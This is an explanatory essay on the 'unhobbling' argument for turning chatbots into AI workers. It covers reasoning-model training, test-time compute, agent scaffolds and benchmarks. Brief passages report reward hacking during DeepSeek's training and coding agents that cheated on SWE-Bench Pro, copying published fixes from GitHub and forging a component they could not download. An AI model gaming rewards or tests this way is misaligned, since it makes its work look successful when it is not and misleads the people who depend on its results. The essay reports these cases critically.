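# Unhobbling as a path from chat assistants to drop-in AI workers

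## The argument as it was made in 2024

Unhobbling means making changes that let an AI model use abilities it already has, rather than training a larger model. The term comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay about where AI was heading over the following decade. Aschenbrenner argued that the chatbots of the time were far less useful than their intelligence allowed, for ordinary reasons that developers could fix, and that these fixes would turn the chatbot by 2027 into a "drop-in remote worker". This would be an AI that joins a company like a person working from home, with a role, accounts and colleagues.

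Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. By June 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios (2024) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. He therefore had a financial stake in his thesis, and *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) raised this as an objection two months later. Most of the essay's 165 pages concern superintelligence, the security of AI laboratories and rivalry with China. The argument about remote workers fills only part of the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, and readers can judge it separately from the rest.

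### What a chatbot could do in mid-2024

ChatGPT and its rivals ran on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers make these models in two stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the internet. It predicts a missing piece, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve the prediction. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but can only continue text. Aschenbrenner called base models "raw and incredibly hard to work with".

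Post-training covers all the training after that. The kind that made chatbots usable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Benjamin Todd describes it in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, human raters judge which of the model's outputs are most useful, and developers then adjust the model to produce more outputs like those. That adjustment is the "reinforcement" in the name.

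GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, outscored the vast majority of high-school students on college entrance exams. It wrote working code and could find some of its own bugs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using a majority vote over 32 attempts. People with doctorates in the relevant field got about 80%. ChatGPT could also browse the web and run small programs.

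Kannegieter collected several failures that were just as striking. GPT-4 answered at most 10% of arithmetic problems correctly once the numbers reached five digits, and the best score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles without words, was 43% against a human average of 84%. Chatbots also made things up, including court cases that lawyers cited in filed briefs.

The larger obstacle to handing over real work was that a chatbot answered and then stopped. 80,000 Hours estimates that models of that generation could work on a problem for about a minute before their mistakes compounded or they drifted off the subject. Todd compares such a model to a bright coworker who answers a question or two on the first day and then leaves the company. An agent, by contrast, is a model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching a folder or running a program, sees the result, and chooses the next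 step, until it reaches the goal or gives up. Agents existed in June 2024, but few people relied on them.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In the chapter, Aschenbrenner counted increases in effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half of one. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a tenth of the calculation, that counts as one OOM, just as if they had bought ten times as many chips.

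Two of the three sources of progress in the chapter, bigger computers and more efficient training methods, fit this scale well. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that together they would add about five OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. The third source is unhobbling, which he described as algorithmic progress that "unlocks capabilities of base models" without producing a better base model, often for a fraction of the cost of pretraining. He thought its gains were on a roughly similar scale to the other two, but he left them out of his chart of OOMs and admitted that they were hard to put into the same units.

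Aschenbrenner's first example was mathematics. Someone who had to answer every hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, however able they were. Until shortly before 2024, people used language models this way. Then researchers found that the same model could solve much harder problems when asked to write out its working step by step, a technique called chain of thought. In his account, a small change in how people used the model brought out an ability it already had. He listed five other changes of the same general kind.

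| Change | What it does | Gain that Aschenbrenner cited |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Trains the model on human ratings of its answers | Raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as a model over 100 times larger without it |
| Chain of thought | Has the model write out its reasoning before it answers | Worth more than ten times the effective compute on maths and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding | Surrounds the model with software that has it plan, propose and criticise in turn | GPT-4 went from about 2% to 14–23% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software repairs |
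| Tools | Lets the model use a web browser or run code | No figure |
| Longer context | Lets the model take in more text at once | From about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to over a million with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Later post-training | Retrains a model that is already on sale | GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems |

These figures measure different things, so adding them up would be a mistake. The hundredfold gain from RLHF is in how much people liked the answers. People will prefer a small model that answers a question to a much larger base model that merely continues it, so the figure reflects usability at least as much as skill. Longer context also fits the list poorly, because it is valuable for giving the model more to work from, not for releasing an ability it already had.

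The best single piece of evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR tried agent tasks on several versions of GPT-4. The bare base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released, with its post-training, succeeded on 20%, and by mid-2024 further post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised the figure to nearly 40%. All the versions shared one base model, so none of the improvement came from a bigger one. The result does not show how much of the improvement came from abilities the base model already had and how much from abilities it learned in the extra training. Even the best version failed most of the tasks. Aschenbrenner also cited a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which found that techniques of this sort typically gave gains equivalent to increasing effective compute 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks.

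### Five limits and three remedies

Much of what held back commercial use, in Aschenbrenner's view, was that models remained "incredibly hobbled". He gave five examples:

- Models had no long-term memory.
- They could not use a computer, beyond a few separate tools.
- They mostly did not think before they spoke. Asking ChatGPT for an essay was like asking a person to hand in their first stream of consciousness.
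- They could hold only short exchanges. None could go away for a week, try several approaches, consult people and come back with a report.
- They were not personalised. A company got a generic chatbot with a short prompt, which knew nothing of its business.

He then named three ingredients that would take a model from chatbot to coworker. Together they cover the five limits. Onboarding covers memory and personalisation, and what he called the test-time compute overhang covers thinking and longer work.

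Onboarding is the simplest to picture. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 had the raw intelligence for a decent part of many people's jobs, but was like a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes earlier. It had not read the company's documents or message history, or spoken to the team. Such a recruit is of little use on the first morning but quite useful after a month. Aschenbrenner suggested that a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) might let a company onboard a model by giving it all that material to read. As an example of how well this could work, he cited a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into it from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context.

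In a footnote to the same chapter, Aschenbrenner noted a gap in this plan. People turn what they read into lasting skill through practice. Reading a textbook in its context window does not change a model's parameters, and he acknowledged that nobody had an equivalent way to move the learning into them. Reading in can make a model well informed for the length of a task, but it does not provide long-term memory, the lack of which comes first on his list of limits.

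Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Aschenbrenner treated each token as a word of inner monologue. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens, the equivalent of a few minutes' thought, and he asked what would happen if it could use millions, which he equated with months of work. He called the difference an overhang because he thought the capacity already existed but went unused. Models in 2024 could read long texts, but when they wrote at length they became incoherent or got stuck. He proposed teaching them habits such as checking their own work, making plans and searching among possible solutions. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward successful attempts, might be enough.

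He considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. ChatGPT in 2024 was, he wrote, like "a human that sits in an isolated box that you can text". He expected that models able to take in images as well as text would soon operate a computer as a person does, joining video calls, sending messages and email, reading shared documents and working in whatever programs the company used. This general skill would replace a separate connection to each tool. He added that it would be fully useful only when combined with longer thinking, since work at a computer usually takes many steps.

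### The worker, the date and the hedges

Aschenbrenner expected all this to result in "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, go through onboarding like a new hire, message colleagues on Slack, use the firm's software and submit changes to its code. Given a large project, it would do the equivalent of weeks of human work on its own and return with the project complete. The closest example in June 2024 was Devin, a prototype AI software engineer, though he said he did not know how well it worked in practice.

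He wrote that by 2027 people would have something more like a coworker than a chatbot, and that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would by then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He used the term AGI to mean a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, and complained that others were watering it down to mean a very good chatbot. His projections run to the end of 2027, so in December 2026 the forecast still has about a year to go.

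Aschenbrenner thought the worker would probably need "somewhat better base models than GPT-4", though possibly not much better, because so much of the gain lay in removing basic limits. His forecast for 2027 is a separate claim, which also assumes about five more orders of magnitude of effective compute. He expected that compute to bring a leap as large as the one from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely string a few sentences together, to GPT-4. If a capable AI worker exists at the end of 2027, it will have had both the larger base model and the unhobbling, so its existence alone will not show which was responsible.

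He also acknowledged that unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped, leaving the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He devoted several pages to what he called the data wall. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a widely used public copy of the web contains only about 30 trillion once simple duplicates are removed. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but after about 16 passes it helps very little. He wrote that without something new, the established way of improving models would stop working, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

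Aschenbrenner expected researchers to get past the data shortage, partly by analogy with how students learn and partly because of AlphaGo's success. A language model in pretraining skims a maths textbook, whereas a student reads a few pages, talks them over, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. Training that resembled the student's method might get much more from the same text. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner called finding an equivalent of that second stage for language models a key research problem. Kannegieter replied that this amounted to faith that researchers would find a solution, and that Go ends in a clear win or loss while most tasks in the world do not, so there is often nothing definite to reward. In the October 2026 revision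 of the article for 80,000 Hours, Todd reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers largely solved the data shortage, but he still gives work without quickly checkable answers as the core of the best case against rapid progress.

### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its dates and its rhetoric, the case for unhobbling as a route to AI workers depends on four claims.

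1. The ability is already latent. A model of roughly GPT-4's quality has most of the intelligence that ordinary office work requires, and something other than intelligence stops it from doing the work. "The raw intelligence is (mostly) there," as Aschenbrenner put it. The claim would fail if some skill that jobs depend on stayed missing until developers trained much larger models.

2. Each fix is small. Removing a limit takes modest engineering and a little extra training, with no discovery on the scale of the transformer, the network design on which all these models rest. Aschenbrenner's own text wavers on this. In the body of the chapter, unlocking long thinking "might merely be a matter of relatively small" improvements. In a footnote it "will require a new kind of training", because hardly anyone has ever written down a month of their own reasoning for a model to learn from.

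3. The fixes together make a worker. Onboarding, longer thinking and computer use must add up to something that can hold a job, with no further missing piece. The chapter offers the least support for this claim. It describes the three ingredients and then the finished employee, and the step between them is an expectation.

4. A worker is easier to adopt than a tool. Companies have to rearrange their work to get value from a chatbot, but they already know how to take on a colleague. From this Aschenbrenner also drew a prediction that the economic value of AI might arrive in a sudden jump.

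Kannegieter disputed the first three. He argued that internet access does not help a model judge which sources to trust, and that breaking a problem into steps helps only if the model picks the right steps and gets each of them right. Both require the general intelligence that models were supposed to have before unhobbling. He also noted that Aschenbrenner made the case largely in conditionals ("it seems possible", "it could") and mentioned hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, once in 165 pages.

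Kannegieter relied a good deal on the claim that language models cannot reason, and cited their arithmetic as proof. That claim has aged badly. Two years later, 80,000 Hours contrasted GPT-4, which could not reliably multiply, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solves important open problems in mathematics. The doubt about reliability has held up much better. Asked why AI has not automated more jobs, Todd first says that it is still unreliable.

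Todd's 80,000 Hours article, first published in March 2025, lists four drivers of progress that overlap heavily with Aschenbrenner's: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking, and scaffolding that turns models into agents. Todd was more cautious about where this progress would lead. In the 2026 version, he extrapolates from current trends to place a general-purpose "digital worker" that can do most virtual jobs in the early 2030s.

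## Thinking longer before answering

Longer thinking was the first of Aschenbrenner's three ingredients to arrive, when OpenAI released a model that did it in September 2024, three months after his essay. Such a model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain puts more computation into the same question without changing the model's parameters. Aschenbrenner's overhang is the gap between the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use well and the millions he hoped for.

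### Months of thought, counted in tokens

Aschenbrenner converted tokens into working time by assuming that a person's inner monologue runs at about 100 tokens a minute and that a working week has 40 hours. An hour is then 6,000 tokens, a week is 240,000, and a million tokens is a little over four weeks. The table compares the essay's rough labels with the token counts this arithmetic gives.

| Tokens of thought | Human time, according to the essay | Tokens at 100 a minute | Increase over GPT-4 |
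|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 300 for three minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 3,000 | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 24,000 | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 240,000 | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | About 3 million for three months | 4 OOMs |

The conversion measures only the amount of text. It assumes that a model's hundred-thousandth token is as useful as its hundredth, which was not true of GPT-4. A person's working month also includes reading, experiments and conversations, which provide information that a model can't get by thinking longer.

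### An exchange rate from a board game

To compare the overhang with the rest of his forecast, Aschenbrenner needed to know how much training a given amount of extra thinking can replace. He took the figure from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of programs trained to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

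The programs followed the design of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns entirely by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising moves for a position, and a tree search follows those moves several turns ahead, using the network to assess each position (or node) it reaches. An experimenter can therefore use computation either to train a better network or to run a larger search during the game.

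Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. About 700 million matches between the snapshots determined their ratings. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes and looked for combinations of training and search that reached the same rating. A program with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth of the computation during play.

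A factor of fifteen is about 1.2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner applied the trade-off in reverse, substituting 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking for one OOM of extra training. He hoped for four more OOMs of thinking, which would equal about 3.3 OOMs of training (4 divided by 1.2). He rounded this down to three, which he compared very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Jones measured searches of 1 to 512 nodes, a range of only 2.7 OOMs, and the calculation goes well beyond it. Even within that range, each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling out as the search grew. Jones also cautioned that the smooth relation between compute and performance could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a similar study of Connect Four and Pentago, includes a similar warning that its results may not describe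 even AlphaZero at Go, chess or shogi, which have far more possible moves and different ways to win.

Language differs from Hex more than chess does, but Jones's explanation still gives some reason to expect the trade to carry over. Computation in training has to improve play across every position that might come up, while computation during a game has to solve only the position on the board. Similarly, a language model answering a maths problem has to solve only that problem.

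Search in Hex has advantages that a language model lacks, though. The rules fix what follows from each move, and the end of the game settles who won. A language model has to assess its own intermediate steps, and one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything after it. Its search also works differently. *o1 a technical primer* explains that OpenAI's first reasoning model has no separate search algorithm and tries alternatives within a single running text. Aschenbrenner had reason to think from Hex that longer thinking would help, but very little reason to expect the same exchange rate.

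### How a model learns to think at length

That first reasoning model was o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported its scores and its use of large-scale reinforcement learning, but left out the training recipe. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a recipe in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to turn a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The training repeats five steps.

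1. Choose questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used maths problems with a definite result, programming problems that come with test cases, and problems in logic.
2. Have the model attempt each question many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. DeepSeek took 16 attempts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, and required only that the reasoning come first and the answer afterwards.
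3. Score every attempt. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against the tests. Attempts that mark off the reasoning from the answer in the required format earn a further reward. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
4. Compare the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary). Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
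5. Adjust the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how much any attempt can shift the model in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), saves a good deal of computation by comparing each attempt's reward with those of the other 15. The usual alternative needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn.

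DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each and about 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It is unclear whether this is the "small amount of RL" that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

The comparison in step 4 is relevant to the idea of an overhang because this kind of training can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If all 16 attempts fail, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded from their results that base models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power release it. They attribute part of that potential to the large amount of mathematics and code in the base model's training data. Over thousands of steps, however, small gains build on one another,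 and the finished model can do things that the base model would almost never have done.

The main test was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got 15.6% of the answers right at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. Its attempts grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. The model began to check its steps and to go back and try another approach, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, or about eleven hours of thought at the essay's rate, and both the length and the accuracy of the attempts jumped.

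This is the clearest evidence for the overhang because the base model was the same before and after. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, showed gains of a similar size, but the evidence is less clear because OpenAI did not disclose whether the two share a base model.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60% | 95% |
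| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human entrants | 11th | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the graduate-level science questions | 51% | 77% |
| MMLU, exam questions across 57 subjects | 88% | 91% |

OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly as the model spent more compute thinking, but each further gain took several times as much compute as the one before. Running the model many times also raised the score, from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and to 93% when a trained scorer ranked 1,000 attempts.

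The science results show a limit to thinking longer. On GPQA's physics questions, o1 scored 93%, up from 60% for GPT-4o. On the biology questions it scored 69%, up from 62%, though the biology figure is rough because it rests on only about 19 questions. A likely reason for the difference is that longer thinking helps with the long derivations in physics problems, whereas many biology questions depend on a fact that the model either learned in pretraining or did not. Hex could not have shown this limit, because its rules and board contain everything a player needs to know.

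### From school competitions to open problems

By 2026 these tests had become too easy for leading models. FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The 43 most difficult form Tier 4. A model may use up to a million tokens, input and output combined, to reason and run code, and it submits an answer that a program can check.

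GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model from OpenAI, solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Its successor GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

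OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had held back from OpenAI, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

Longer thinking accounts for only part of this rise. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on the firm's general index, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. Aschenbrenner's calculation increased the number of tokens and held the quality of each one fixed. Developers have since improved the quality as well, and a FrontierMath score does not measure the two effects separately.

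With FrontierMath nearly exhausted, attention moved to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose problems that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it gets one attempt with $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). At its price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most 6 million tokens, or 25 weeks of thought by the essay's conversion. The budget, at least, matches the bottom row of Aschenbrenner's table.

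By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. OpenAI had settled many of those 17 that month in a single release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Tokens, minutes and dollars

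Developers now offer an effort setting that controls how long a model thinks. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its index at all five settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's output rose from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. A score of 58 was about the level of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper and faster line of models, and 66 was the best of any model at the time. An elevenfold increase in tokens thus raised the score from a cheap model's level to the top, which is the closest present-day counterpart to Jones's trade. The gains also flattened in the same way. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and the highest scored one point more at $3.76.

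Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, collected the figures that Artificial Analysis measured for it:

- an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task
- more than four minutes before the first token of a response appeared
- 275 million tokens over the whole index, almost four times the median for competing models

Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated these averages by dividing the total time, cost and tokens by the number of tasks. The firm revised its index after testing Fable 5.1, so the two models' costs are not comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, so the token price does not explain the cost per task.

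$26.54 is trivial compared with the cost of a day of a lawyer's or an engineer's time, but far too much for something a person does in two minutes. O'Shei suggests that such a model suits jobs that can run overnight, such as software verification, formal proofs or the review of legal documents. It works poorly in live conversation, and the delays add up in an agent that calls one tool after another. A remote worker who returns a report after 45 minutes is quick, but one who goes silent for four minutes during a customer's call is too slow.

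Customers can pay to shorten the wait. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster at double the price, which could at best cut a 45-minute wait to 18 minutes. Customers can also have the model think less. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at the maximum, and everyday work seldom needs the maximum. The Ruby on Rails project (2026), which maintains a popular framework for building websites, tested 17 models on its own coding tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes and a cost of about $1.20 per run.

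### Work without an answer key

Training a reasoning model starts with questions whose answers a program can mark, but much office work can't be marked this way, because no program can tell whether a memo is persuasive or a plan is sensible. The gap was already visible when OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The raters strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks in ordinary language.

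DeepSeek's R1-Zero was good at mathematics but hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek made a usable product, DeepSeek-R1, by adding several thousand conversational examples and further rounds of training. The company had no automatic way to check answers to general requests, so it trained a separate model to predict which of two answers was better, using 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3.

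Such a stand-in for a checker becomes less reliable as training continues, because the model finds ways to score well without writing better, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage. This training on general requests improved everyday answers far more than the training on reasoning did. On AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chat responses, the main round of reasoning training raised the score from 50 to 56, and the later general training raised it to 88. Guo and colleagues concluded that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks that nobody can score reliably.

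A checker also matters when the model is in use. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and used test cases and a trained scorer to choose which to submit. It earned 213 points, while choosing at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. It didn't need to select programs then, because the competition's own grader identified the ones that worked. Extra computation helps only when something can tell a good answer from a bad one.

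Slow checking has been less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning than having no way to check answers. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering in early 2025 because the tests took too long to run, and R1 improved little there. By September 2026 the leading models' scores on software engineering were close to their scores on mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on scales that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

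Extra thinking improves open-ended professional work only slightly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports results from AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis test built around multi-week projects with thousands of source files. Claude Opus 5 met 58% of the quality criteria at its maximum setting, which took over 36 minutes and cost $17.79 per task, and 56% at a lower setting that cost $10.41. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the general index in September, but its presentations on AA-Briefcase were worse than its predecessor's.

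Astra uses 27,000 tokens on an average task, which is four and a half hours of monologue on Aschenbrenner's scale. Fable 5.1 uses 78,000, or thirteen hours. Both are about 100 times what he credited GPT-4 with in 2024. Some budgets run to millions of tokens, and Astra settled two open problems in mathematics within such a budget, but the clearest gains at that length come where a machine can confirm the result. The overhang was real for mathematics and a good deal of programming, and developers have used much of it. For work that a person has to judge, this ingredient is only partly in place. Longer thinking also leaves open how long a model stays on course when it has to act as well as think.

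## Scaffolding that turns a model into an agent

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or check whether its software fix worked. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that does these things for it and runs the loop that makes the model an agent. Aschenbrenner's remote worker could not exist without scaffolding, because a worker has to act on its thinking and respond to the results.

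### One run, step by step

Suppose a security scanner lists a program installed on a Mac as "Sample.app" when it should list it as "Sample". *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task much like this. A developer gives the bug to an agent, and the run goes roughly as follows.

1. Instructions. The scaffold assembles the first prompt from general instructions, the bug report and a description of each tool the model may use. The plainest scaffolds offer a single tool, a command line.
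2. Tool call. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a search for the code that reads program names. The scaffold has to work out whether this text is a command, a final answer or a garbled mixture. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which ran 14 models on identical scaffold code, 3.3% of the tool calls did not fit the format and the scaffold rejected them.
3. Result. The scaffold runs the command, usually inside a sealed-off copy of the project, and adds the output to the conversation. An error message is also a result. If a command hangs, the scaffold has to stop it, and one popular scaffold, mini-swe-agent, kills any command after 30 seconds.
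4. Next step. The scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model writes another command. Here it opens the right file and changes the code to drop the ".app" ending.
5. Test. The model asks for the project's tests, and the scaffold runs them. If one fails, the model gets the failure message and tries again. Dan and colleagues studied three models and found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task.
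6. Stopping. When the model replies without asking for a tool, the scaffold treats the job as finished. Otherwise it stops the run at a limit on time, steps or money. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes and graded whatever repair existed at the deadline.

The stopping rule is crude because it relies on the model to determine when the work is done. In that study, most failed runs failed because they went on too long. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

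The fourth step also creates a problem that grows during the run, because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn. By the hundredth command, the model may still be reading a long test log from the fifth. The history eventually fills the context window, and every token in it costs money. Scaffolds therefore shorten long outputs, delete old ones, or replace the earlier conversation with a summary written by the model. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports live experiments with its Copilot coding agent in which shortening selected outputs saved 5.5% of usage costs and a more compact prompt for one tool saved 2.9%. Cutting too much adds costs back, because the model then has to rerun commands to recover details it has lost.

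### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the benchmark that Aschenbrenner used as evidence for scaffolding, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood at the time, and its repair counts if it passes the tests that came with the original fix. The jump from about 2% to 14–23% that Aschenbrenner cited came from the scaffolding of Devin, which the start-up Cognition built. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives 13.86%, the low end of that range. An unaided model had to write its repair in one attempt, without running any code, so a good part of the gain probably came from being able to explore the code and try again.

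On the same day in March 2024, METR (2024) reported a much smaller gain from scaffolding. On its agent tasks, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 had added 26 percentage points, about as much as the step up from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's further work on improving the agent added 8 points, which could have been chance. Together, the two gains roughly equal the rise from 5% to nearly 40% that Aschenbrenner cited, which suggests that most of that rise came from post-training.

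SWE-bench itself became unreliable as a measure of progress. OpenAI released a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and dropped it 18 months later in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct fixes. There were also signs that the models' training data had included the solutions. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later found in an audit that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

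Dan and colleagues repaired the successor in October 2026, fixing or removing 480 of its 731 public tasks and leaving 642. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of these (99.4%). The repair also had to address cheating, which scaffolding makes possible by giving a model a working computer. One leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those solutions held up once the testers blocked the site. Other agents forged a software component that they could not download. The new version lets an agent connect only to its own model and grades each repair in a fresh copy of the project. It cannot rule out that models remember the original fixes, which are older than the models.

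The 2% and 99.4% figures come from different sets of tasks, but the newer set was meant to be harder, and agents have clearly become much better at this kind of work. The figures alone don't show whether the scaffolding or the model improved, but testers can check by changing one and keeping the other the same.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are the best-known coding agents. METR (2026) compared their designs with its own two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a bare loop in which the model acts, gets the result and chooses its next action. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, further copies rate them, and the scaffold runs only the best-rated one. Codex is close to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also basically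 a loop, but it can start subagents, extra copies of the model with separate conversations, to search the code or plan. Both products come with long instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

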